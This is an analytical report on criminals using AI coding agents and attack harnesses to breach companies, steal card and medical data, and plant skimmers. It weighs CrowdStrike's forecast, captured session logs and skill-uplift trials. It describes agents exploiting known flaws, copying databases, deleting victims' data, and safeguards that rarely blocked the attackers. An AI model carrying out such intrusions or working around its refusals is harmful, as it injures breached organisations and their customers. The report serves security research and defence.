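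The thief took details of at least 600,000 unexpired credit cards, all from two companies. About 488,000 belonged to US cardholders, according to InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026). The agents had also helped plant skimmers, hidden scripts that copy card details as customers pay. Sela's summary mentions skimmers at five companies, while Constantin reports 19 confirmed victims and more than 100 other affected websites. Sela's count may cover only part of the campaign. At one wine retailer, an automatic task restored the skimmer every two minutes after the company redeployed its site.

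The $25 in the title of Sela's report is the average price of a completed scan and does not include the cost of all the scans and attacks that failed to produce a breach. The operator spent $7,005.71 on models in the four weeks to 25 August, and Gambit estimated a total of $12,000 to $18,000 by mid-September. If the rest was spent evenly over the last three weeks, about $1,400 to $3,100 went on the six days in which the agents breached 27 companies. That is roughly $50 to $120 per breach, before servers and labour, close to NorForge's estimate for the later campaign.

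The AI cost two to three cents per stolen card. Nobody has published what the thief earned, but selling the cards for just ten cents each would bring in $60,000, more than three times Gambit's highest cost estimate.

The agents also deleted some victims' own data, including a bicycle retailer's, while following playbook instructions to remove traces of their work. The thief had no obvious reason to destroy this data, and doing so is counterproductive for a thief who wants a shop to keep taking payments. A person checking each deletion might have prevented the damage, so the operator's light supervision probably made the attacks more harmful as well as cheaper.

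Gambit contacted many of the affected organisations and worked with the internet company Cloudflare and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation to take down the thief's servers. InternetUA reports that, according to Cloudflare, the thief kept setting up new ones.

Two months later, the security company SOCRadar found another exposed server with Strix and Cairn on it. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) describes how the server's operator pointed Strix at 26 payment and affiliate companies between 17 and 25 November and took card data from three. SOCRadar had only medium confidence that Cairn's agents extracted the cards, and it did not attribute the thefts to a known group. The total of 737,793 cards was higher than in September, but only 400,250 were unexpired, so the earlier thief probably had more cards that still worked.

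## The four groups behind CrowdStrike's warning

CrowdStrike published the study behind its warning on 21 October 2026. It covered four previously undescribed groups that were active between May and August. One worked in Chinese, one in Indonesian, one in Russian, and one in both Spanish and English. Their targets included health care organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia.

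The four groups work in different languages, which makes the evidence somewhat stronger. Gambit's card thief and the main group in NorForge's study could be the same people, but these four are less likely to be one crew counted several times. The difference in languages also suggests that hackers in separate communities took up AI agents within a few months of each other.

On 25 October, Cedar News' *Crecen los ciberataque con agentes de IA en Argentina* (2026) reported that attackers using AI agents had breached at least 15 Argentine health organisations and stolen medical records. The country, sector and date fit CrowdStrike's study, so the two may well describe the same attacks, but this is unconfirmed.

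Geller wrote that the groups used agents to "automate aspects of their hacking campaigns", so people still did part of the work. According to his headline, agents helped hackers "even without detailed instructions". On the four-level scale, the campaigns were at least "directed", because agents ran commands against the targets. A hacker who gives an agent only a loose goal is closer to "supervised" or "delegated". The models' safeguards did not stop the groups.

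### Simple and sophisticated harnesses

Two of the groups had sophisticated harnesses and two had simpler ones. Cairn is a good example of the sophisticated kind. With a simpler one, a hacker might give one coding assistant a goal and access to a network, much as Aurora did with Cursor.

A harness makes up for a model's weaknesses. It can store results that no longer fit into the model's input, divide a large job into smaller ones and restart a stuck agent. A model that plans well and detects its own mistakes should need less of this help, so it can do more with a simple harness. The model improvements that Jessica Ji described would also explain why simple harnesses now work.

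"Simple" describes only what the attacker had to set up. Commercial coding assistants already search files, keep track of long tasks and recover from errors. Their developers put a lot of work into those features, and a hacker can use them without understanding how they work. Elaborate harnesses are also free to download, including Strix, Cairn and ARTEX, which runs a hierarchy of agents. An attacker without engineering skill can therefore use either a simple harness that works well enough or a sophisticated one.

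This makes CrowdStrike's conclusion about engineering more plausible than its four cases alone would. It also makes the complexity of a harness a poor measure of its user's skill, since a beginner may install Cairn and an expert may choose a plain coding assistant for convenience.

### The argument about token budgets

CrowdStrike concluded from the two groups with simple harnesses that the budget for tokens, and not "engineering complexity", is the main thing that keeps such a campaign from growing. The company moved directly from the break-ins to the budget. For the conclusion to follow, the argument needs some steps in between:

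1. Two groups ran their agents with simple harnesses.
2. Both groups broke into numerous organisations.
3. An attacker therefore does not need a complex harness to break into many organisations.
4. With a working harness, more attempts lead to more breaches, and every attempt costs tokens.
5. No other limit, such as a shortage of suitable targets, stops the campaign from growing before the money runs out.
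6. The token budget is therefore the main barrier to a larger campaign.

The first half of this argument is strong. CrowdStrike reported two large campaigns that used simple harnesses, and one would be enough to refute the claim that large campaigns require complex harnesses.

How many attempts lead to breaches is harder to assess. If an attacker has a budget *B*, and each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of breaches is *B* × *p* / *c*. With the rough figures from the Cairn campaign, a budget of $5,000, a cost of $4 per attempt and a success rate of 8% give 100 expected breaches. Doubling the budget would give 200 if the new targets were as easy to breach as the old ones.

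Doubling the success rate to 16% would also give 200 breaches, and a better harness might do that without any extra spending on tokens. Engineering and tokens can therefore partly replace each other. If a simple harness succeeded in only 4% of attempts, its user would need $10,000 to make 100 breaches, which is $5,000 more than at 8%. A criminal who can't program might pay that. In this example CrowdStrike is right that engineering is no longer a barrier to entry, although it still greatly affects how many breaches an attacker gets for the money.

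A comparison of harnesses can't show that budget is what limits attackers. That would require figures on what each group spent, preferably for groups with similar harnesses and very different budgets. The argument would have good support if a group that spent ten times as much breached about ten times as many organisations. If it breached only twice as many, something else would be limiting its growth.

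By the published estimates, neither the 1,200-website campaign nor the card thefts cost more than $18,000 in tokens, which many people could afford. If the price of tokens were the only serious obstacle, there would probably be a very large number of such campaigns, but Fagerland found little more than 20 Cairn panels that he thought were malicious. There may be many more, since he could see only the unprotected ones. The method was also new, and criminals may have needed time to hear about it. If neither of these explains the small number, something else must be keeping people out, perhaps the fear of arrest or the difficulty of making money from access.

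The price of tokens probably matters more to an attacker trying to get into a well-defended institution than to one working through a list of small shops. Eight days after its warning, CrowdStrike published *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), about a spying group that it links to China. Trent (2026) reports in *ARTEX at Scale* that the agents in one of that group's intrusions used about 1.4 billion input tokens on planning alone. Those tokens would cost $140 at an illustrative price of 10 cents per million, or $4,200 at $3 per million. Even the lower figure is 28 times NorForge's estimate for an average Cairn project.

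The ARTEX figure also shows that a sophisticated harness doesn't necessarily save tokens. A system in which many agents plan, report to each other and revise their plans can use far more tokens than a single agent. The extra tokens are worth the money to an attacker only if the planning gets the agents into places that a simple harness could not reach.

Some attackers can avoid paying for tokens by using a stolen AI account. Others can run an open-weight model on their own machines and pay for hardware and electricity instead. Access to computing power still limits both groups, which is broadly consistent with CrowdStrike's argument, but that access is harder to measure than spending on tokens.

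### Whether four cases are enough

Four cases can show that something is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens. A security company tends to learn about attackers when they reach its customers or leave traces. A group that spends its money and breaches nobody leaves much less to find. If 20 groups had tried simple harnesses and 18 had failed, a study of the known successes would still include two groups that broke into many organisations.

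The sample would be too small even without this problem. If CrowdStrike had picked two groups with simple harnesses at random, both would have succeeded about one time in 20 even if the true success rate were only 22%. Two successes could therefore come from a method that works for nearly everyone or from one that fails most of the people who try it.

Cases reported by others make it less likely that CrowdStrike's four groups were a fluke. VentureBeat cites a Bloomberg report that a few Russian-speaking hackers used commercial AI tools to help them break into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control traffic into a network) in 55 countries within five weeks. The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* describes a group called CyberCartel, whose agents attacked more than 400 financial targets in Latin America, according to a cybersecurity startup.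 The number of targets breached may be much lower.

These cases show that small groups can attack on a large scale with AI. They are less useful for comparing harnesses, because investigators differ on what counts as an attack, a breach or a sophisticated tool. The cases may also overlap, since CrowdStrike's groups and CyberCartel both attacked organisations in Latin America, and security companies often give different names to the same hackers.

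### Easy targets and damage per victim

The groups with simple harnesses may have succeeded because they attacked weak targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simple harness breaches 100 of 1,000 poorly defended organisations and a sophisticated one breaches 120. From those results alone, engineering would appear to make little difference. But against 1,000 well-defended organisations, the simple harness might breach one and the sophisticated one 20.

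Hospitals and local government offices often run old software and have few security staff, so the Latin American victims could belong in the first category. But being a health care provider or public body doesn't prove that an organisation was an easy target. The best evidence would be how the agents got in, because an unpatched flaw that had been public for years would suggest weak security, while a previously unknown flaw would suggest a capable attacker.

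If the victims were easy targets, that would weaken CrowdStrike's argument about engineering more than its warning. Poorly defended organisations are common, and many hold sensitive data. A criminal who can breach only those organisations still has plenty of victims, and has little reason to pay for a better harness until those victims run out.

The phrase "numerous organizations" also leaves open how much harm the victims suffered. The number of breaches is a poor guide to this. In the card thefts that Gambit investigated, for example, all of the unexpired cards came from two of the breached companies.

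Simple harnesses may do less damage per victim. Getting into a website may take one successful exploit, but finding the valuable data behind it can require an agent to remember what it has learned over many hours and to move between several machines. Shared records and long-term memory should help most with that kind of work. Aurora did this work with an ordinary coding assistant, but skilled people were directing the agent from task to task and may themselves have kept track of what it learned.

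The Argentine case shows how serious a breach can be, because a medical history can't be replaced like a stolen bank card and criminals can use it for blackmail years later. To compare the damage fairly, CrowdStrike or another investigator would have to look at what each group took, how long it kept its access and what the recovery cost the victims. They would also have to compare similar organisations, because a hospital has more to lose than a marketing website, whichever harness the attacker uses.

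### Whether older tools would have worked

Agents mostly use methods that hackers already had. Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked several campaigns for Unit 42, the research team of CrowdStrike's competitor Palo Alto Networks. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, they found that the attackers' agents relied on standard tools. SiliconANGLE's *Agentic AI is compressing attacker intrusion timelines to minutes* (2026), based on an interview with Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's head of counter adversary operations, also identifies speed as the main change, more than any new technique.

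The four groups might have succeeded without AI agents, at least where the agents got in through security holes that automatic scanners could also have found.

But these tools take skill to use. A scanner may report dozens of possible weaknesses, most of them false alarms or dead ends. Somebody has to recognise the promising one, choose a suitable exploit and work out why the first attempt failed. Beginners often get stuck at these steps, which an agent can do for them. An agent using standard tools could therefore give an unskilled person abilities that the tools alone did not.

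A researcher could test this by running an older scanner against copies of the same systems, using the groups' entry points. The share it breached without expert help would give a rough estimate of how many victims the groups could have had without AI. It would also help to know whether a group had already spent years breaching similar organisations by hand. If it had, the agent would mainly have made it faster, but a group without that experience might owe its success to the agent. These groups were new to the public record, so outsiders have no earlier campaigns to compare.

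CrowdStrike's forecast concerns people who lacked the skills to choose targets and profit from attacks. If agents mainly make attackers faster rather than more capable, the greatest gains may go to groups that already have those skills.

### The 12-month forecast

Cybersecurity Dive paraphrased CrowdStrike as warning that hackers with little skill are "likely to become a lot more dangerous" within the next 12 months, a period that ends on 21 October 2027 if counted from publication. The paraphrase doesn't quantify "likely" or "a lot more", and "dangerous" could mean that these hackers will hit more victims, do more damage to each one or breach more kinds of organisation.

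The study compares harnesses, not people's skill, so it supports this forecast only indirectly. Aurora's hackers were clearly skilled and used a simple set-up. If CrowdStrike's two groups were also skilled and used simple set-ups, their success would show that experts no longer need to build elaborate software, but it would tell us little about what beginners can do.

Anthropic's evidence has a similar gap. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) states that AI has removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers. The cases in that report included an espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. Students who can produce exploits may lack experience, but they probably aren't low-skilled in CrowdStrike's sense. AI could help good hackers match the best ones while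 leaving beginners well behind.

The table lists some findings that would help to decide the matter by October 2027.

| What to look at | Would support the forecast | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers | Newcomers whose instructions show that they don't understand the agent's results | Established groups that work faster |
| The victims | Organisations that repair known flaws promptly | Websites that older scanners could already breach |
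| The outcome | Ransom payments, sales of stolen data or long disruptions | Access that owners remove before anyone uses it |
| The effect of cheaper tokens | More campaigns by newcomers | More campaigns only by experienced groups |

A simple count of attacks would be less useful, because it could rise if skilled groups became busier or if researchers got better at finding exposed servers. CrowdStrike also changed its method in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that the company's annual threat-hunting study used to count only intrusions in which a person was at the keyboard, and now includes automated attacks. The new method is probably better for studying agents, but it makes comparisons with earlier years unreliable. If CrowdStrike keeps to it, the edition covering the year to June 2027 will allow a fairer comparison,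 although it will miss the last months of the forecast period.

The number of groups that CrowdStrike tracks doesn't settle whether AI is bringing new people into hacking, either. The company added 24 in 2025, as many as in 2024. But its list of named adversaries favours organised groups that researchers can follow over time, so a teenager who breaches ten companies in a week and then stops might never appear on it.

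CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in the forecast. Its announcement of the threat-hunting study quoted Meyers as saying that successful organisations will "use AI to defend at the speed of the adversary" (CrowdStrike, 2026), and the company sells software for that purpose. A warning about low-skilled hackers is especially good for business because it applies to small organisations that skilled attackers might have ignored. CrowdStrike's commercial interest is a reason to want the evidence behind the forecast, but it doesn't mean the reported breaches didn't happen.

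The argument about token budgets serves that interest less well. If the main barrier for attackers is the money to buy tokens, AI developers can slow them down a lot by closing their accounts, and the price of open-weight models matters more than any product CrowdStrike sells.

The forecast will probably come true in a weak form, with some people with little skill breaching organisations they could not have breached without an agent. It is much less certain that such people will cause a large share of the damage, since they would also have to choose worthwhile victims, avoid arrest and get paid. Lists of victims can't show how much of this an unskilled attacker can do. The instructions the attacker typed and the mistakes the agent had to correct are better evidence.

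## What a low-skilled attacker did with Claude and Codex

In June 2026 the security research group OALABS published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, an analysis of more than 1,000 sessions that one hacker had run with AI agents, including everything he typed. The report describes how he got into at least 14 companies. He mostly used Claude Code, and a little of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least one generation behind the best models available at the time. OALABS judged the hacker to be unskilled, so he resembles the people in CrowdStrike's forecast more than Aurora's experienced gang does.

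### How the researchers got the sessions

The hacker had broken into a server that belonged to a friend of the researchers and was using it to attack others. Hackers often route their traffic through someone else's server to hide its origin, but this one had put complete copies of Claude Code and Codex there. The agents stored their session logs on the same server, and the friend downloaded these along with the hacker's working directory before cleaning up the machine. The logs include the hacker's requests, the tools the agents used, the models' written reasoning and the requests that the safeguards blocked.

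The hacker had stolen the copy of Claude Code from a software developer, who had used it on a rented server for harmless work such as designing websites. According to the logs, the hacker broke into the server on 2 February 2026 and two weeks later transferred its entire contents to a machine they controlled. OALABS had to put the sessions in chronological order to tell the developer's from the hacker's, and had Claude write a program to help.

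The directory also contained other stolen copies of Claude, which suggested to the researchers that he did this routinely, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). If these copies were still signed in to their owners' accounts, other people may have been paying for his tokens, and the budget that CrowdStrike considers the main barrier would then have been a small obstacle for him.

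Logs like these are the best available evidence of how a person and an agent divide the work, because they record both sides of the conversation. A researcher can check who first suggested an idea and who noticed a mistake. But they leave out anything the hacker did without the agents, such as typing commands himself or getting advice from a friend. These logs also come from one directory on one server, so he may have breached more than 14 companies.

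Researchers get such logs mainly from careless attackers. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Talos, the security research team of the networking company Cisco, draws on a large collection of prompt logs from malicious users' machines and credits the attackers' mistakes with making such research possible. Such a collection will not include hackers who delete their logs or keep their agents on a machine nobody else can reach. If careful hackers also tend to be more skilled, the logs will make attackers who use AI look less skilled than they are.

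### Why OALABS judged him unskilled

OALABS based its judgement partly on how little the hacker told Claude. His requests were often vague, sometimes only a few words asking it to survey a target, and Claude supplied the technical steps. The researchers wrote that the agent provided much of the structure and execution "that the attacker appeared to lack".

He also revealed who he was. He asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which gave his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, while using the agent to investigate a suspected break-in on one of his own machines, he confirmed his home IP address. From this and other evidence, OALABS concluded that he was a young man living in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia.

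Neither reason is conclusive. An expert may also type a vague request, because it saves time and the agent usually knows what to do. The instructions for the main Cairn campaign were under 100 Chinese characters long, and nobody has taken that as proof that their writer was a beginner. Hiding one's identity is a separate skill from breaking into computers, and Aurora's hackers, who were clearly capable, left their server exposed to the internet.

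"Low-skilled" seems a fair description of the hacker, but he was probably not unskilled, since he also knew some things that a complete beginner would not. HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI’s Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities* reports that he gave Claude ranges of internet addresses and queries for a search engine that indexes exposed machines. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* adds that he supplied some login details, though it does not explain where he got them.

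Better evidence of the attacker's skill would come from the moments when Claude got stuck. An expert would often spot the problem and suggest a different approach, while a beginner could only tell the agent to try again. OALABS has the material to count these moments. The overall quality of the attacks is much weaker evidence, because the agent did most of the technical work. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) similarly says that the sophistication of an operation no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. An investigator who had seen only the damage at the 14 companies might have thought the attacker was much more experienced.

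### How a typical breach went

The hacker picked the targets and asked Claude to survey them. Claude identified the services running on each machine, looked up publicly known flaws in them, wrote exploit code and tried it. He gave little further guidance at this stage.

Once Claude had confirmed that it had broken in, he pushed it to go further. It collected passwords and access keys, listed the contents of databases and copied entire production databases (the ones a business runs on) to a server he controlled. The stolen data included invoices, financial records, personal information and logins for cloud services. Claude then wrote a report on each victim that covered how it had broken in, what it had found and how much money the data might bring.

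The exploits were enough to get the attacker into 14 companies, but they used known vulnerabilities that already had fixes, some for years. Installing the fixes would have protected a company from these exploits, though not from a stolen password. This limits what the case can show about Claude's abilities, because turning a published flaw into a working exploit is much easier than discovering a new flaw.

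In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) called the attacks "partially automated". On the four-level scale they were mostly "directed", because the hacker moved the agent from one stage to the next. Some came closer to "supervised", because he sometimes gave Claude several targets at once and told it not to stop for his approval.

Uren also thought the hacker could by then have automated as much of the work with an open-weight model, such as Qwen 3.6, running on his own machine. The OALABS researchers thought less restrictive models, such as the Chinese model Kimi, could probably do the same work. Neither Uren nor the researchers tested this on the 14 companies' systems.

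### What he failed to get

The most valuable single target was a Bitcoin wallet holding close to 70 bitcoins, worth millions of dollars. The hacker copied the encrypted wallet database from a machine but did not have the password. He had Claude design a system to spread the password guessing across 14 machines he had already compromised, some of them government machines.

The plan would have helped only against a fairly weak password. Fourteen equally fast machines get through the guesses 14 times as quickly as one. Adding one random character to a password made of letters and digits would more than cancel that gain, because it multiplies the possibilities by 62. Nothing in the logs confirms that he got the coins.

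He had no clearer success with the rest of the data. Claude ranked the victims by how much he might earn from each, in a report titled "Goldmine", and the agents eventually listed options for him, including extortion, selling the data and stealing funds directly. But the dollar amounts were a model's estimates, and nothing in the logs confirms that anyone paid him, though he could have sold something without telling the agents.

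The models' safeguards mostly did not stop him. OALABS counted nine policy violations from Claude and one from Codex, or about one for every 100 sessions. Help Net Security reports that most came up when he asked about making money. VPN Central lists several kinds of request that Codex refused, including scanning live targets and navigating the dark web, even though OALABS counted only one Codex violation. Most likely, a model can decline in its own words without the service recording a formal violation. If so, the agents refused him more often than the ten violations suggest.

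### What skill uplift means

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that computers have separated skill from ability. Breaking into systems once required skill, but the number of unskilled attackers, known as script kiddies, grew as ready-made tools spread. AI widens the gap further because it can choose and adapt the tools as well as supply them.

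Schneier worries that people can gain this ability without the training that teaches experts a moral code. Doctors know how to poison people but rarely do, which he attributes to their long training. This argument may not fit hacking well, since plenty of skilled hackers are criminals and many of them learned outside any profession. But more people able to hack could mean more attacks, even if newcomers were no less ethical than experts.

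Skill uplift is the difference between what a person achieved with AI and what the same person would have achieved without it. The hacker in Addis Ababa breached at least 14 companies with AI, but how many he would have breached without it is unknown. The uplift is at least 14 companies if he would have breached none, and at least four if he would have breached ten with older tools.

The logs don't show how much he would have achieved without agents, because they cover only his work with them. Guessing from his lack of skill is risky, because he might have downloaded working exploits for the known flaws or bought stolen passwords. But his vague requests give little reason to think he could have adapted an exploit that failed at first.

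Researchers can address this by randomly dividing people into two groups, giving only one group AI and comparing the averages. If the groups are large enough, differences in skill and motivation should roughly cancel out. Having one person do the same task twice wouldn't work, because people remember the solution.

### What the trial with 157 people found

The largest such trial on complete cyberattacks was run by RAND, a non-profit research organisation, for the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 participants worked on security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, and only half could use AI. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, so a person still had to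 carry out each step.

The challenges included three complete attack chains, in which participants had to go from finding a weakness to controlling the system. AI made little measurable difference to how many people finished. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without it. On the easiest one, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background.

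The researchers describe the uplift estimates for completing the chains as generally statistically insignificant, meaning that chance could plausibly have produced them, but the true uplift may not have been zero. Suppose 80 of the participants were novices, split evenly between those with and without AI, and about 30% of them finished the easiest chain. Chance alone could produce a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups in either direction. A trial of that size would often miss an effect that mattered a great deal in practice.

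Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences were also not statistically significant. They are hard to interpret because they exclude everyone who gave up. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, but slowly, their times would have lowered the AI group's average speed, and the true gain in speed would be larger.

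AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as AI helping them get started, through some mix of basic knowledge and motivation. Refusals slowed participants down. Half of those with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those refused had to follow up three or more times.

### A smaller study of novices

Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, found clearer signs of uplift by measuring how far people got instead of only whether they finished. In their study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight attack tasks, each divided into steps. Some had AI-written code, and others had only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 1.71. The interval excludes zero but ranges from a negligible benefit to almost two steps.

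A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less convincing. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would outperform a randomly chosen person without it. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes an even chance (50%), so the result is compatible with no benefit.

The weaker participants seemed to gain most. Among people who did tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of their gap to the top performers. Part of this could be an artefact. If Che and colleagues identified the weaker participants by their results without AI, some will have had a bad day and would have improved next time anyway. The pattern agrees with RAND's larger estimates for novices, but neither study is strong enough to establish it.

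### From chatbots to agents

RAND's trial was out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the original trial had eight hours and help from chatbots, but almost never solved the harder ones. The researchers gave Claude Code simple requests that showed no real knowledge of security, and stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

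This follow-up had no new human participants, but the earlier trial provides a rough baseline: almost nobody completed the harder challenges without AI. If novices with Claude Code did as well as RAND's researchers, the uplift on those challenges would be close to the maximum possible. Novices might do worse, though, because the researchers knew what a solution looked like, and a novice might stop too early or believe a false report of success. Some novices may also struggle to install the program, although a chatbot can help them with that.

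Both the models and the way they were used changed between the two RAND studies, so comparing the studies can't show which change mattered more. The difference between a chatbot and an agent probably mattered a lot, since an agent takes over the steps where beginners tend to get stuck.

The low cost and high speed may also make the models look slightly more capable than they are. One model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same system, so its attempt was not a fresh test. Sperisen and colleagues treat this reuse as a finding in its own right, because agents might exploit a partly repaired system in the same way.

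Competitions provide more data but a less reliable comparison. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers a 72-hour contest in which 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted at least one of 36 challenges. The AI teams completed challenges at a significantly higher rate, but they had registered themselves as AI teams, and people who can connect an agent to a hacking contest may already have been better than average.

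The hacker in Addis Ababa used an agent and a model released after those in RAND's trial, so the follow-up is the better guide to his case. But nobody was defending the systems in RAND's challenges, and every system was certain to have a way in. Some real companies would have noticed the attack or had nothing the agent could exploit. He still found enough companies without either protection to carry out 14 breaches, though that count leaves out any he tried and failed to breach.

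A more informative trial would randomly assign novices either an agent or the tools script kiddies already use, and have them attack systems that people are defending. RAND recommends including active defenders in future tests, though it says this would be much more complex and expensive. The trial could also follow participants beyond the break-in. RAND's challenges ended once someone solved them, whereas the hacker still had to find a buyer, extort a victim or guess the password to a wallet.

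## The DeepSeek agent that exposed its own operator

The hacker in Addis Ababa left the technical work to an agent, which got him into 14 companies. In 2026, a more experienced hacker's agent failed to break into anything, and investigators attributed every confirmed breach to attacks the hacker had run by hand.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, published the case on 30 July. A Chinese-speaking operator in Zhuhai ran a DeepSeek model inside Hermes Agent, the open-source harness that Gambit's card thief also used, and gave it orders through the messaging app Telegram. The operator also maintains a program that gathers newly disclosed flaws from 17 sources, has DeepSeek pick out the exploitable ones and sends alerts. This suggests that the operator had technical experience and was already used to letting a model make such judgements. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the researchers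 believed the operator was independent of any state.

### Who broke into what

In half of the operation, the agent looked for targets, downloaded published exploit code and launched attacks by itself. The operator carried out the other half with ordinary scanning scripts and exploits. The table groups the attacks the way Unit 42 did.

| Target | Who ran the attack | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|
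| A program for building AI applications | Agent | None |
| A program for automating office workflows | Agent | None |
| Citrix network appliances | Operator | Data taken from three organisations |
| Servers for data-analysis notebooks | Operator | Commands run on 11 servers |
| Nine web servers | Operator | Attempts only |
| Three VPN gateways | Operator | Attempts only |

Unit 42 called the manual operations "separate from the autonomous AI campaigns", which it said "did not achieve full compromise of any of their intended targets". Its detailed account describes no partial successes by the AI campaigns either. The often-repeated figure of more than 460 targets includes both manual and autonomous attempts.

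The data from the three organisations came from the appliances' memory. The operator searched the data for login cookies, which can let an attacker take over a signed-in user's session, but it is unclear whether the search found any. One victim was a government body in Malaysia, which the operator attacked over several days with increasingly refined settings. There could be more than three victims, because the 11 notebook servers may belong to other organisations and the operator had deleted a list of further targets.

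Several accounts blurred the line between the autonomous and manual attacks. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) opens by saying that an autonomous set-up breached at least three organisations, and distinguishes the manual attacks only later. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) states that most of the automated attacks failed but that the attacker's tooling "did manage to succeed in three exploits", without mentioning that a person carried those out. Paganini's *AI Runs the Hack* (2026) is more careful in its text than in its title, and states that the AI "never fully broke in anywhere" during its autonomous runs.

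Unit 42 added to the confusion by stating in its summary that the agent's research led it to seven higher-value vulnerabilities, although the report's table marks five of them as manual. One of the other two was in the product the agent had just given up on.

Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* connects the two halves differently, claiming that intelligence gathered by the AI let the operator turn quickly to manual attacks. Unit 42 described no such handover and gave no dates for the manual attacks, so they may have come before the agent's work. The two may still be linked, since the researchers thought the agent might have downloaded part of the exploit code that the operator kept.

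The agentic attacks failed, but the operator may also have used AI in the manual attacks that succeeded. There were signs that the operator had used OpenAI's Codex in the folders where the exploits were developed. The chat logs were missing, but Unit 42 called the overlap between those folders and the successful attacks "notable". OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

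### How the agent chose its targets

The evidence for the autonomous half comes from one session on 7 May. The agent began with the program for building AI applications and found 84 installations online, one of which it identified as vulnerable. The published exploit also worked only if the owner had chosen certain settings, and this owner had not. The agent judged that the number it could exploit was "probably 0" and decided to look for something more widespread.

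This was a good decision, because even with a 1% chance of success at each of the 84 installations, attacking all of them would have produced less than one breach on average. The agent compared 10 product families by how many installations were online, then looked at which published exploits were popular and how serious the flaws were. It chose the workflow program, which had about 647,000 installations worldwide and 25,209 in China.

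The agent sampled about 100 of the 25,209 addresses, checked the software version on roughly 40 and found three that were vulnerable. The exploit needed a web form that anyone could use without logging in, and the only forms the agent found on these machines required a login. It then scanned more than 50 of the remaining addresses and found no open forms either.

A sample of 100 can show that a target is unpromising, but it can't rule out exploitable machines. If the 100 machines had been chosen at random and had all responded, finding no usable one would suggest with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of the total were exploitable, which still allows for up to about 750 machines in China. Most of the machines did not respond, so the real number could be higher. The recovered log ends here, and nobody outside the operation knows whether the agent gave up or continued.

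Unit 42 thought the sampling was probably meant to save computing power. But search services often return results in batches, so the agent may simply have used the first batch.

The agent made a better decision in leaving the first product than in choosing the second. It had already found vulnerable machines when it reread the code and noticed that the exploit needed an open form. It had failed on the first product for much the same reason, and could have checked each exploit's conditions before comparing the products. It also assumed that attackers were using the exploit code widely because the code was popular, but many people may save such code only to study it.

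The researchers gave a generous estimate of the time saved, writing that the system did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". Even 200 hours would allow two hours for each of 100 addresses, far more than a person with a simple script needs to check a version number. Comparing the 10 product families would take a person longer, but probably days at most.

They also called the margin of failure "narrow", because targets with weaker settings would have been open to attack. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from the University of Texas security centre UT Austin RSOC, repeats this argument. The argument holds for any single machine, but the agent looked at about 180 installations of the two products and found none that met the conditions, so such machines may be rare. Rarity protects owners less when searching takes little effort, because an agent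 can keep looking until it finds a vulnerable machine.

How much the operator supervised the session is also uncertain. UT Austin RSOC wrote that the operator sent one instruction "and walked away". The original report said only that the researchers could not recover any input after the first task. If the operator gave none, the session belongs at the delegated end of the four-level scale.

### The exposed files

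The researchers found all this because the agent made a mistake. In response to a Telegram command, it started a file server, a program that lets other machines download files. It ran the server from the operator's home folder. An experienced hacker would have used a separate folder containing only the files to be shared. As a result, anyone who came across the server's address could read the exploit scripts, target lists, access keys and logs of the agent's sessions.

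Unit 42 blamed the agent, while Paganini blamed the attacker for "one careless mistake". The wording of the operator's command would help settle this, but it is not public. The agent chose a careless method if the operator only asked for a way to transfer a file, but it was following instructions if the operator named the folder. The exposure was almost certainly unintended, since the operator had been careful elsewhere, emptying exploit folders after use and turning off Codex's stored logs.

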